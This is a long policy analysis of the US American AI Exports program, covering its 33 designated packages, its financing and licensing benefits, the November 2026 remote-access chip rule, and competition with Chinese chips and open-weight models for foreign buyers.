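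Some applicants may have learned of decisions before the public did. The Department of Commerce promised to notify each applicant, whether or not it selected the package, and the call doesn't tie these notices to a public announcement. By 8 October, the program's website included an answer to the question "Why was my proposal not selected for the program?" This is weak evidence that Commerce had already turned some applicants down, since it could have written the answer in advance.

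Any early decisions probably came after the first week of July. On 6 July, the International Trade Administration wrote in its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) that it would review every application and that the Secretary "will issue final designation determinations" after consulting other agencies. It didn't mention any packages the Secretary had already accepted. A decision on a complete proposal filed on the first day would have been more than two weeks overdue by then.

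The delay matters more for the on-demand route, where each team has an active deal and a foreign ministry that already has a Chinese offer might not wait. If a team applied on 30 November and waited as long as the teams that filed on 30 June did for the announcement, it would hear in mid-April 2027 rather than in February.

### The 33 packages

Commerce received 78 applications and designated 33 packages, or 42 percent. The 78 may include incomplete proposals, because Commerce published the count less than a week after the deadline, before the period for checking the last ones had ended.

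The department's published list names 19 anchor companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to an IANS report in the Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Salesforce and Armada have also announced that they lead teams.

Armada calls itself "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company". In this context, "sovereign" usually means that a country or organization controls its own data and systems, which appeals to governments worried about depending on foreign technology.

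Several companies lead more than one package. The average is about 1.7 packages per anchor, but the distribution could be very uneven. For example, if three companies lead more than one, one of them could lead as many as 13 while the other two lead two each and the remaining 16 anchors lead one each.

A company might have good reasons to lead several teams. It could offer large data centers to Gulf governments with one group of partners and cheaper cloud services to Latin American hospitals with another. A chipmaker could also pair the same hardware with different developers' models. But a foreign buyer might then find fewer than 33 real alternatives on the menu, because the same company could be the main supplier in several packages.

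A count of anchors also omits companies that take part without leading a package. The Wall Street Journal's advance report, which EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) also relayed, included Anthropic among the expected companies. But a model developer could supply models for several packages without leading any, so the Journal's report doesn't establish which companies are anchors. The Free Press Journal article doesn't either, because it singles out companies with Indian American chief executives.

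Neither the Free Press Journal article nor Stan's gives the packages' target markets, though every applicant had to name its markets and its foreign competitors there. If most of the 33 packages are for countries where Chinese companies are strong, Commerce probably gave a lot of weight to reducing dependence on China. Commercial opportunity may have mattered more if most are for Western Europe and Japan.

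### The other 45 applications

Commerce may have refused most of the remaining 45 applications or only a few, since the published totals are consistent with either. Stan describes the November packages as the "first 33", so more may follow, and some applications may still be under review. Teams may also have withdrawn their proposals, combined them with others or failed to answer officials' questions.

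An applicant that Commerce turns down can submit a revised proposal with a short explanation of what has changed. The call doesn't describe an appeal process, so an applicant that thinks officials misunderstood its proposal would have to revise and resubmit it.

The filing window closed on 30 June, and the call gives no separate deadline for revised proposals, so it is unclear when an applicant could try again. The Department of Commerce labels the spring window "Round 1" on the program's website, so it may be planning another round. An applicant with a foreign buyer could instead use the on-demand route, where it might be able to drop the part of the package that caused the problem.

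### Published grounds for refusal

The Department of Commerce explains in its FAQs that it won't select an application if designation is not in the national interest. It then gives four possible areas of concern, which match the four considerations in the call, and adds an example in two of them:

- On compliance, the consortium might be unable to affirm that it meets the ownership requirements.
- On national security, people associated with a member might be under criminal investigation or indictment over compliance with export controls.

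The department gives no examples for policy goals or cybersecurity.

The ownership example closely matches the call. If Prairie Scan's model developer couldn't show that Americans owned and controlled 51 percent of it, the team would know the problem and could look for another developer.

The example about criminal investigations is much broader. It covers people who haven't been charged, so a package could fail because of someone whom prosecutors later cleared. The person only has to be "associated with" a member, which could mean a director, an ordinary employee or perhaps an outside consultant, and the member doesn't have to be the anchor. If investigators suspected an export manager at Prairie Scan's cloud company of helping a customer get chips illegally, Commerce could turn down the whole package, including the work of companies that had no dealings with the manager.

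There is a reasonable argument for this caution. American officials would be recommending the package to foreign governments and moving its license applications up the queue. If prosecutors charged someone at the cloud company a month later, the government would have been promoting a company while investigating its staff for breaking the rules that the program is supposed to uphold. The government loses little by waiting, since it can designate the package later.

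But an innocent team could find this kind of refusal very hard to fix. People often don't know they are under investigation, and officials may not be free to tell them. Commerce promised to notify unsuccessful applicants, but not to give reasons. Prairie Scan might spend months improving its cybersecurity when it needed a different cloud company.

The published example doesn't show that Commerce refused anyone on this ground. It also isn't a reason to suspect any particular company missing from the list. That company may not have applied, may have joined a team without leading it, or may still have an application under review.

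### Are the criteria too vague?

In June 2026, while teams could still apply, Winter-Levy and Tawil criticized the standard, arguing that Commerce had not defined "national interest" and that its criteria gave applicants too little guidance.

Applicants know from the call that 51 percent US hardware content earns a presumption in their favor, that certain security standards count, and that competition from a country of concern generally strengthens a proposal. A team with an entirely American package, good security and a Kenyan buyer who is also talking to a Chinese company can be fairly confident of its chances.

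The criticism is more convincing when the considerations conflict. For example, Prairie Scan might consider adding Malaysia to its target markets. A Chinese competitor there would strengthen Prairie Scan's case on policy goals. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's concern about the diversion of chips from Malaysia could count against the package on national security. The company can't tell from the call whether adding Malaysia would help or hurt its proposal.

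The size of a sale raises a similar problem. A $10 million package might keep a small country from choosing a Chinese system, while a $1 billion package for Japan might displace no Chinese supplier but bring far more revenue to American companies. Both could serve the order's aims, and Commerce can accept both. But it still has to decide how little Chinese competition, or how small a sale, is enough, and applicants have no way to estimate either threshold.

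This uncertainty is harder on small companies than on large ones. Microsoft can pay lawyers to prepare a proposal for several possible interpretations, and can afford to lose the money. A small labeling company might decide that applying isn't worth it. Companies with good contacts in Washington may also have a better idea of what officials want, whether or not anyone intends to favor them.

Vague criteria also make it harder for outsiders to notice favoritism or inconsistency. If Commerce accepted one package and refused a similar one, it could almost always say that the target markets or security considerations differed.

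### The case for discretion

Still, a detailed scoring system might have worked badly, because the packages can range from a national data center to an app for farmers, and a formula that suited one would probably not work for the other. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that favored exporting cloud services, warned that packages "limited to data center-scale" would exclude many important customers. It wanted Commerce to encourage offers of different sizes because many developing countries need smaller systems or haven't settled their AI priorities, and Chinese competitors could still gain a foothold there. Points for total sales or for the number of chips would have discouraged smaller offers.

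Applicants can also meet a precise rule while doing little to serve its purpose, as when a team reaches 51 percent US hardware content by adding American pumps. If Commerce gave points for naming a Chinese competitor, every proposal would name one. Officials with discretion can disregard an added pump or a named competitor when it makes little difference to the proposal's merit.

Some reasons for a decision are also hard to publish. The State Department might know that a foreign minister is about to lose office, or that a government has privately promised a contract to a Chinese company. Officials should be able to use that information without publishing it in the Federal Register.

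These are good arguments against a fixed formula, but weaker ones against giving applicants more guidance. Commerce's Advocacy Center also makes national interest judgments, yet it publishes its reasons for making exceptions on US content. Commerce could have done something similar here, using a few hypothetical cases to show how it would weigh a risky destination against strong Chinese competition.

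IFP also suggested a more specific check, for evidence of sustainable demand. Officials could look at whether a ministry has the staff and budget to keep using a system after the first contract ends, without scoring the answer. Commerce's call refers to "demonstrated demand", but a single letter of intent might satisfy that even if the ministry could afford the system for only one year.

Before it wrote the call, Commerce asked for comments on how to evaluate proposals, among other topics, in an October 2025 request for information published in the Federal Register. Winter-Levy and Tawil therefore seem right that applicants deserved more guidance, even if an exact definition of national interest was never realistic.

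### What the choices say about the standard

With 33 designations made, applicants have a little more information than they had in June. A company could lead more than one accepted package, which fits a system without a cap or formal ranking. Companies from very different parts of the stack can also succeed as anchors.

Commerce also doesn't seem to have reserved the program for companies that need help to enter foreign markets. Salesforce says in its own sales pitch that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Its package could still open markets that it wouldn't have reached alone, but Commerce evidently didn't treat extensive foreign sales as a reason to refuse a proposal.

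The presence of companies like Microsoft and IBM on the list does not establish that Commerce preferred large companies. Large companies may have applied more often, and they were better placed to meet the requirement for international experience. If, for example, 70 of the 78 applications had large anchors, a neutral review would be expected to choose mostly large anchors. Testing for a preference would require the names of the unsuccessful applicants, who have little reason to publicize a refusal.

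Future applicants could learn even more from the reasons for any refusals. If officials turned applicants down only for ineligible owners, Chinese subcontractors and similar problems, "national interest" meant little more than following the rules, and future applicants could rely mostly on careful legal review. If officials also refused packages that met every published requirement, they must have relied on their own judgment of the market, the competition or the companies. Commerce could show which happened by publishing the number of refusals under each of its four considerations, without naming any company.

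## What a designated package receives

The teams behind the 33 packages can expect some help from American officials, but the Commerce Department guaranteed them very little. Under the International Trade Administration's call, a package goes on the menu and receives "one or more" of four benefits, when officials judge this to be in the US interest:

- introductions to foreign officials, and advocacy in specific deals;
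- opportunities to appear at program events;
- priority in export-control matters, including license reviews;
- priority referrals to the agencies that finance exports.

Read literally, this means a team could get one appearance at a trade event and nothing else. The agency also wrote that designation doesn't guarantee a license, a loan, a sale or any particular form of advocacy.

The Department of Commerce promises on the program's website that designated teams "receive priority access to federal financing". Under the call for proposals, however, they get only referrals, and each lender keeps its own legal limits and standards. The call is the safer guide because it contains the formal terms.

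### Introductions, advocacy and the menu

An introduction matters most to a company that foreign officials have never heard of, and less to one like Microsoft. If Prairie Scan, the hypothetical crop-disease company, wrote to Kenya's agriculture ministry on its own, it might never get a reply. An American commercial officer in Nairobi could probably arrange a meeting.

Advocacy comes later, when there is a contract to win. The US ambassador might write to the minister in support of Prairie Scan's bid, or the Commerce Secretary might bring it up during a visit, but the ministry can ignore both.

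Buyers can also use the menu to find a supplier themselves. The department describes the packages on it as "vetted", a word that a foreign ministry could easily misunderstand. Officials had to consider ownership, security and export-control risks, but the call didn't require them to test the products. Prairie Scan's place on the menu wouldn't show that its app can tell a diseased cassava leaf from a healthy one.

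Designation isn't exclusive either. Commerce may support another designated team, or an American company outside the program, for the same contract. If three packages suited the Kenyan ministry, the commercial officer could introduce all three teams. Antitrust law would still prohibit the teams from agreeing on which one would bid.

Officials already do this sort of work on a large scale. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits the department's Advocacy Center with $383 billion in deals between 20 January 2025 and October 2026. The figure for the same period of the Biden administration was $73.4 billion. These totals cover exports of all kinds, so they are little help in predicting what advocacy will do for AI packages, and they don't show how many of the deals companies would have won without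 help.

### Who will do the work

The Foreign Commercial Service, the part of Commerce that helps American exporters abroad, leads the program overseas. It has about 200 personnel and is present at roughly a third of US diplomatic posts, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report on a congressional hearing in July. Officials at the hearing raised concerns about staff shortages at Commerce and the State Department. Doubts also arose at the hearing about whether the two departments had clearly divided their responsibilities.

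Two hundred people spread over the 80 foreign markets where Commerce says it has staff would average two or three per market. They also have to help companies that sell other products, such as tractors and medical devices. The figure may leave out locally hired employees, who often do much of the work in commercial offices, so the shortage could be less severe than it looks.

David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for the service, told the hearing that its offices cover about 95 percent of the world's economic output. Most large buyers are in those countries, but the coverage is less suited to the aim of reducing dependence on Chinese AI, because small, poor countries can depend on Chinese suppliers too. In a country without a commercial officer, a team would probably have to rely on State Department staff at the embassy, who have many other duties.

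Fogel also said the 78 applications were probably three times as many as the department had estimated. If Commerce planned its staffing around the lower estimate, officials may have to choose which of the 33 packages to promote actively, as the wording of the call allows.

### Where the money could come from

Commerce can refer a team to three agencies that offer different kinds of finance.

| Agency | What it can offer | Example | Main limits |
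|---|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank (EXIM) | Loans to foreign buyers, guarantees on bank loans, insurance against nonpayment | A loan to a Kenyan ministry for American servers | The deal must support US exports and meet rules on US content, and EXIM must reasonably expect repayment |
| International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) | Loans, guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance | A stake in a company that is building a data center in Nairobi | It mainly supports investment projects in developing countries |
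| Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) | Grants for feasibility studies, pilot projects and technical assistance | A study of whether the ministry needs its own servers | It pays for preparation rather than the main purchase, and works in developing and middle-income countries |

The agencies can help at different stages of one project. USTDA might pay for the study that leads the Kenyan ministry to buy servers, and EXIM might then finance the purchase. If a private company in Nairobi built a data center instead and rented capacity to the ministry, DFC could invest in the company or insure investors against expropriation.

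EXIM has done the most to adapt its terms to the program. The day after Commerce announced the program, EXIM pledged to support it, partly through an existing scheme for exporters facing Chinese competition (EXIM, 2025). In May 2026 it launched an initiative for AI exports, now called ExportSI.

Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) explains that EXIM relies on tools like guarantees and insurance rather than direct subsidies. With a guarantee, the Kenyan ministry borrows from an ordinary bank, and EXIM repays the bank if the ministry doesn't. The bank takes less risk, so it may charge less interest or agree to a loan it would otherwise refuse. EXIM offers guarantees and insurance for medium-term deals, such as buying cybersecurity tools. For long-term projects like data centers, it can also lend directly.

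The initiative changes two of EXIM's usual requirements, according to the agency's page on it. Exporters can submit a simplified statement instead of a detailed certification of where a product's content comes from. If Commerce has designated the technology, EXIM also applies more flexible US-content rules and can count some foreign content toward the amount it finances.

If a contract includes $60 million of US content and $20 million of qualifying foreign content, EXIM could base its support on $80 million rather than $60 million, an increase of one-third. EXIM's page also gives an increase of roughly one-third, or more than $80 million, apparently for a sample deal that would otherwise receive about $240 million.

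This may be the most concrete benefit of designation, although it isn't in the call, which Commerce published before EXIM launched the initiative. It is especially useful for packages with foreign-made chips, which might have trouble meeting EXIM's ordinary US-content standard. It doesn't help a buyer with poor credit, because EXIM still requires a reasonable assurance of repayment.

The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts EXIM's unused lending capacity at more than $100 billion. That is how much EXIM could still lend under its legal limit for exports of every kind, and Congress hasn't reserved it for AI. At the launch, EXIM (2026) spoke more cautiously of "potentially billions in financing" for AI exports.

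Neither EXIM's launch announcement nor its page on the initiative names a designated package that has received money. Commerce designated the packages on 16 November, so a loan by early December would have been surprisingly quick. It is unclear whether DFC or USTDA has committed anything.

### A faster review or an easier standard

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews priority license applications sooner but applies the same test to them as to other applications. If it would have refused to license a shipment without priority, it might still refuse, only sooner.

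An easier review standard would improve the applicant's chances. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will deny some exports unless the applicant gives strong reasons to approve them, and it reviews others case by case without presuming an outcome. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Nextgov/FCW reported in May, however, that few sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, seemed to have gone through.

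The call doesn't ease the approval standard for any chip or country. Faster approval still helps, because a Chinese competitor with its own chips doesn't need to wait for the US government. A ministry that must spend its budget by year-end might choose the supplier that can promise a delivery date.

It is uncertain how much faster the review will be. Commerce offers "priority consideration" as far as the law and agency procedures allow, and gives no deadline. The priority applies to particular transactions, so a team needs a deal before it can use this benefit. Priority may also help less if the largest chip exporters all belong to designated teams, because their applications could fill much of the priority queue.

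### The November 2026 chip rule

On 16 November, the day Commerce designated the 33 packages, the bureau filed a rule that makes some of their possible sales harder. The rule took effect three days later, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. As an interim final rule, it applies while the bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

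The first part concerns data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often use chips in another country over the internet. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's guide, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that its export rules didn't cover cloud computing services.

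Companies now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so around 760 of them reach the threshold. The bureau counts data centers that share resources as one system, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several small sites.

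It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. Two companies that each rent 500 H200s would exceed it only if counted together. Wiley describes the limit as applying to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A cautious operator would add the two customers together.

The bureau reviews these applications case by case. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. Data centers that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license.

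The second part of the rule is the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. This exemption doesn't extend to the rule on Chinese customers, so an American-owned data center in Jakarta may still need a license:

| Owner of a Jakarta data center | Little or no computing power for Chinese companies | More than the threshold for Chinese companies |
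|---|---|---|
| Indonesian company | License needed because of the location | License needed because of the location and the customers |
| American company | No license needed under the new rule, but the exporter must report | License needed because of the customers |

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so a team with a standing offer for Southeast Asia can't be sure which of its markets will need licenses next year. Commerce may also impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, and could then be promoting a package in a country it is penalizing.

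The Commerce officials who promote exports may have had little influence over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

### A sale in Indonesia

Melati Data, a hypothetical Indonesian company, wants to build a data center in Jakarta and rent computing power to local hospitals and banks. A designated American team offers it $100 million of equipment, including 2,000 chips as powerful as the H200. Melati would need to borrow most of the price.

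1. **Introduction.** A commercial officer in Jakarta brings the two sides together. This step can fail if the officer is too busy or Melati isn't interested. The officer might also introduce a rival American team.
2. **Letter of interest.** During the negotiations, the team asks EXIM whether it might finance the deal. A letter of interest shows that EXIM is willing to consider a loan, but it isn't a commitment. EXIM checks at this stage whether the deal looks financially sound, so it may turn the request down.
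3. **Contract.** The ambassador speaks up for the American offer, but Melati can still choose a Chinese supplier that is cheaper or can deliver sooner.
4. **License.** The team needs a license because Melati is Indonesian. The bureau reviews the application early but may refuse it if, for example, Melati can't explain who its customers will be. It may also attach conditions that Melati won't accept.
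5. **Loan.** Melati makes a formal application to EXIM, which may decide that the company has too few signed customers to repay $80 million. Timing is also a risk. The Deep Dive's *EXIM Board Set to Vote Thursday on ExportAI Initiative* notes that any export license a deal needs must come before EXIM money can flow, so a slow license review delays the loan too.

The restrictions continue after delivery. Suppose that a year later, a Chinese online retailer asks to rent 800 of Melati's chips. That exceeds the threshold of about 760, so Melati would need a license of its own, even though the original export was legal. The exception would probably apply if the retailer only wanted to recommend products to shoppers, but it wouldn't apply if the retailer wanted to train a chatbot.

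The team could avoid the Indonesian license requirement by having an American cloud company own the data center and rent capacity to Melati. Melati would no longer need a loan for the equipment, but the cloud company would have to pay for the data center and might ask DFC for help. Melati would also lose control of the machines, which could be a serious drawback if its hospitals wanted an Indonesian company to hold their records.

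### Qatar's separate agreement

No designated team has an agreed number of chips, but the US government offered Qatar one a week after the designations. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), published on 23 November, describes an agreement to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The department values the exports at tens of billions of dollars.

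The agreement seems to be separate from the exports program. The announcement doesn't mention the program, a consortium or a designated package, and Commerce would have had an obvious reason to credit the program if it had produced such a large deal. The two governments made the agreement directly, and it covers only chips, while a pre-set package has to cover all five layers. Commerce compares the agreement to earlier deals with other countries in the region.

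The chips come with requirements on physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and the bureau will monitor compliance. Within those limits, the agreement gives Qatari buyers a much better idea of how many chips they can get than Melati would have. Melati's American supplier is near the front of the queue, but the bureau hasn't agreed to approve any chips.

Designated teams may still benefit from the Qatari agreement. If Microsoft, which leads at least one package, operated one of the data centers, it could receive some of the 200,000 chips. But the announcement doesn't make designation a condition, so an American cloud company outside the program could apparently receive some too.

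## Will the program win markets from China?

The chips promised to Qatar could earn American companies tens of billions of dollars without costing a Chinese company a single sale. Many sales of the 33 packages could do the same. But the Trump administration also presents the exports program as a way to compete with China, and that argument rests on four premises:

1. Without American competition, Chinese suppliers could lock in important markets, meaning that customers would find it hard to leave later.
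2. Foreign buyers want what the program offers.
3. Federal support changes which deals happen.
4. The program steers this support to the markets that matter most.

If one of these is false, the program may still help American exporters, but it will do less to reduce other countries' dependence on Chinese AI.

### Is AI like 5G?

The fear of lock-in comes largely from experience with mobile networks. Winter-Levy and Tawil worry that "a version of the 5G story could repeat", with Chinese AI built into important digital systems across the developing world. The Chinese company Huawei built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks and leads the expansion of 5G in more than 30 African markets, according to *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, a Consensus Drift newsletter essay written soon after the call opened.

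A phone company with Huawei's 4G antennas has good reasons to buy Huawei's 5G equipment too. The old and new parts work together, its engineers know the system, and the offer may include a cheap loan. American officials could urge phone companies to choose another supplier, but they had no large American maker of complete mobile networks to recommend. Consensus Drift traces the idea behind the exports program to this experience. Both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration concluded that keeping Chinese suppliers out requires a credible alternative.

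The comparison is imperfect because American companies lead in AI chips and in the most capable models, so the United States starts with much more to sell. Customers can also replace parts of an AI system separately. Suppose a Kenyan ministry runs a Chinese model on Huawei servers. Its staff could switch models by downloading another one and testing it with their software, but to switch servers they would have to buy new ones and adapt programs written for Huawei's chips. Leaving Huawei would be even harder if it had also lent the ministry the money for the servers and trained the staff.

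Lock-in is therefore a bigger danger with data centers than with models. So far, however, China has had more success abroad with models.

### Chinese chips abroad

In December 2025, China was exporting few advanced AI chips. CNAS, a Washington think tank, explained in its comments to the Commerce Department, *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), that China couldn't make enough of them and kept most for its own companies. Alibaba and Huawei were already marketing "AI in a box", a bundle of chips, cloud services and models for buyers with little technical experience.

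During 2026, Huawei looked for foreign customers for Ascend, its line of AI chips:

- In June, a Huawei cloud executive said the company was considering using the chips in Latin America, as Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.
- In July, Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, described reported plans to enter the South Korean market in the last quarter of the year.
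- In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) named Malaysia and Egypt as markets that Huawei was exploring.
- On 30 November, Huawei began offering overseas customers a computing service based on its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

Most of these were plans. The November service does let foreign customers buy computing from Huawei, but its existence doesn't show how many have done so.

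Malaysia came closer to a large purchase. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reported in September that the government was evaluating Huawei's chips for a $494 million project to keep national data under domestic control, despite an American warning about those chips (Stan 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). The government had not yet announced a supplier. If it chose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to have preferred Chinese accelerators to American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*, which cites Bloomberg.

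This is good evidence that Huawei can compete for an important government contract. It is also evidence that lock-in hasn't happened yet, at least in AI chips, since a contract in late 2026 would have been the first of its kind.

The American government may have made the American offer less attractive since then. Under the November chip rule, an American supplier would need a license to send advanced chips to Telekom Malaysia, the state-linked company that manages the project, because the company is Malaysian. The supplier wouldn't need a license if the data center were American-owned, but foreign ownership would defeat much of the purpose of a project meant to keep data under Malaysian control.

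It is hard to tell how many chips Huawei can spare for export. CNAS warned that large American sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would make it easier for China to export its own chips, presumably because Chinese companies would need fewer of them at home. The United States relaxed its rules on the H200 in January 2026. But according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the H200, to push them toward Chinese chips. That policy gives Huawei more customers at home and probably leaves it with fewer chips to sell abroad.

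The Straits Times notes that Huawei's chips also still trail Nvidia's best. The gap matters a great deal to a company training a large model, but less to a ministry that wants to translate documents or answer citizens' questions. The ministry may care more about the price, the loan and the delivery date.

### Chinese models abroad

Chinese open-weight models have spread much further than Chinese chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a platform that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and a majority in 2026, with roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models.

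The 61 percent covers only use through OpenRouter, not the world market. It leaves out someone who uses a chatbot on the developer's own website, or a bank that gets a model directly from its cloud company. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. The figure also doesn't distinguish an American startup from a Kenyan ministry.

National projects are better evidence of how the exports program will fare against China, because governments are among the buyers it hopes to attract. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Language may be part of the reason. CNAS wrote that Chinese open-weight models outperformed American alternatives in many languages, including less widely spoken ones.

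But a country that builds on Qwen doesn't depend on China the way a phone company depends on Huawei. Alibaba can't take back weights Singapore has already downloaded, and Singapore can run them on American chips. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, Singapore's existing model would keep working while its engineers adapted another one. Switching would take some time and money, but Singapore wouldn't have to replace a national network.

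Chip controls may have contributed to both patterns. CNAS credits them with limiting China's hardware exports, while Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that they pushed China to build cheaper, open technology and give it away. Both could be right, because a company short of chips can't supply many data centers but can still let anyone download its model.

The lock-in premise is partly right. The danger is mostly in the future, and it seems greatest in countries where Huawei already runs the phone networks and a Chinese bank is willing to lend. This gives the United States a reason to act early, but not to treat every country that uses Qwen as a lost market.

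### What buyers mean by sovereign AI

A country has sovereign AI if it controls its AI systems, but definitions differ somewhat on how much it has to control. Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as the ability to control the technology's use, development and regulation. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a newsletter piece, defines it as access to AI without relying on foreign powers.

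A Kenyan hospital using American technology could meet much of the Axios definition by keeping its records on its own servers, deciding who may see them and following Kenyan law. It wouldn't meet the stricter definition as long as it needed American chips and an American company's model.

CSET's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, a summary of an essay by Pablo Chavez, describes how the United States offers partners control over how they deploy American technology. Many of those partners want sovereignty so that they can rely less on American systems and policy decisions, and this difference is a problem for the program.

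France's Health Data Hub shows how strong this wish can be even in an allied country. The French government hosted the platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Winter-Levy and Tawil, this led to years of controversy over whether the US government could access the data, and France finally switched to a domestic provider.

Microsoft faced this opposition without official American branding. A package that American diplomats promoted might attract more opposition, because critics could cite Washington's involvement as proof of its intentions. Still, France had a domestic provider to turn to. A country without one has to choose among foreign companies, and a Chinese cloud would raise similar questions about the Chinese government.

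An article in Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that India is also hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because American export policy has become less predictable. India could hedge by building its own models, using open-weight models from several countries, or continuing to buy American chips while securing another supplier. American companies would lose some business in each case, but only some of these choices would increase India's dependence on Chinese AI.

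### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department itself supplied the strongest argument for hedging. On 12 June 2026, while consortia were still preparing their proposals, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, in this case those against cyberattacks.

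Anthropic couldn't determine its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans. Access returned on 1 July. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. They add that the administration extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

There was a serious argument for acting quickly, because attackers could have used the models against banks or power grids if the safeguards had failed. But foreign buyers would have noticed that an American official could cut off their AI systems overnight for reasons that had nothing to do with them. If a Kenyan ministry had been using Fable 5 to process crop insurance claims, it would have had to find another model or stop processing claims for nearly three weeks.

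The risk depends on what the ministry buys. An order can almost immediately stop access to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Servers already in Nairobi would normally keep working, although the ministry might need new licenses for replacements. An open-weight model on those servers would also keep working, even if the American company supporting it had to stop.

Other suppliers quickly took advantage of the episode. Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

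Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three releases as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising, but at least the first two models must have been well under way before 12 June, because a capable model takes more than a day to build. The releases show what sellers thought would appeal to customers, not how customers responded. There is little direct evidence that the order caused a government to cancel an American contract.

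Chile even moved closer to the United States while the models were unavailable. On 26 June, its ambassador signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips, computing and AI. According to *Conscious Dependence* (Amigo, 2026), one attraction is that the alliance aims to reserve access to frontier models for its members. A government that fears losing access can try to become independent of the United States or to become a partner that Washington won't cut off. Chile seems to have preferred the second approach, though the declaration doesn't commit it to buy anything.

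### Can the program offer sovereignty?

In reply to these concerns, officials told Axios that the program is flexible and lets foreign partners keep control of their data and infrastructure. Under the International Trade Administration's call, a buyer can also choose a single layer, or a package in which a National Champion Enterprise from its own country supplies the model or most of the hardware.

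So the Kenyan ministry could buy American servers, keep them in Nairobi, hire a local firm to maintain them and use an open-weight model. This would address most worries about who can see the data. The Institute for Progress wants the government to favor packages like this where sovereignty is a concern. It mentions data centers inside the buyer's country and confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it.

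The reply is weaker on the risk of losing access. Nothing in the call limits the US government's power to stop a shipment or a model, and designation doesn't protect a package from a new export rule. To reassure buyers, Commerce could promise notice before withdrawing a service, except in emergencies. But the June order was meant to deal with an urgent danger, so the exception might have covered it.

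The government could also give buyers more say in what they are offered. Winter-Levy and Tawil propose that, for a few important deals, Commerce and the Trade and Development Agency turn a foreign partner's needs into a written request. American companies would submit offers, and the partner would choose among them. A Kenyan ministry that asked for a Swahili system that works with poor internet connections might then get one, instead of choosing from packages that companies had designed without consulting it. Competing offers would also make the ministry less likely to become dependent on a single company.

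Winter-Levy and Tawil see an advantage in full-stack packages because they make customers less likely to switch to Chinese suppliers later. Customers may refuse the packages for the same reason. Better design can't entirely remove this conflict, because a package that leaves the buyer more freedom is easier to accept but gives the United States less long-term assurance of keeping the customer.

Foreign demand for American technology is strong, as the agreement with Qatar shows. Demand for a package with official American branding is less certain, and probably weakest in countries that want to keep good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

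### Would the sales have happened anyway?

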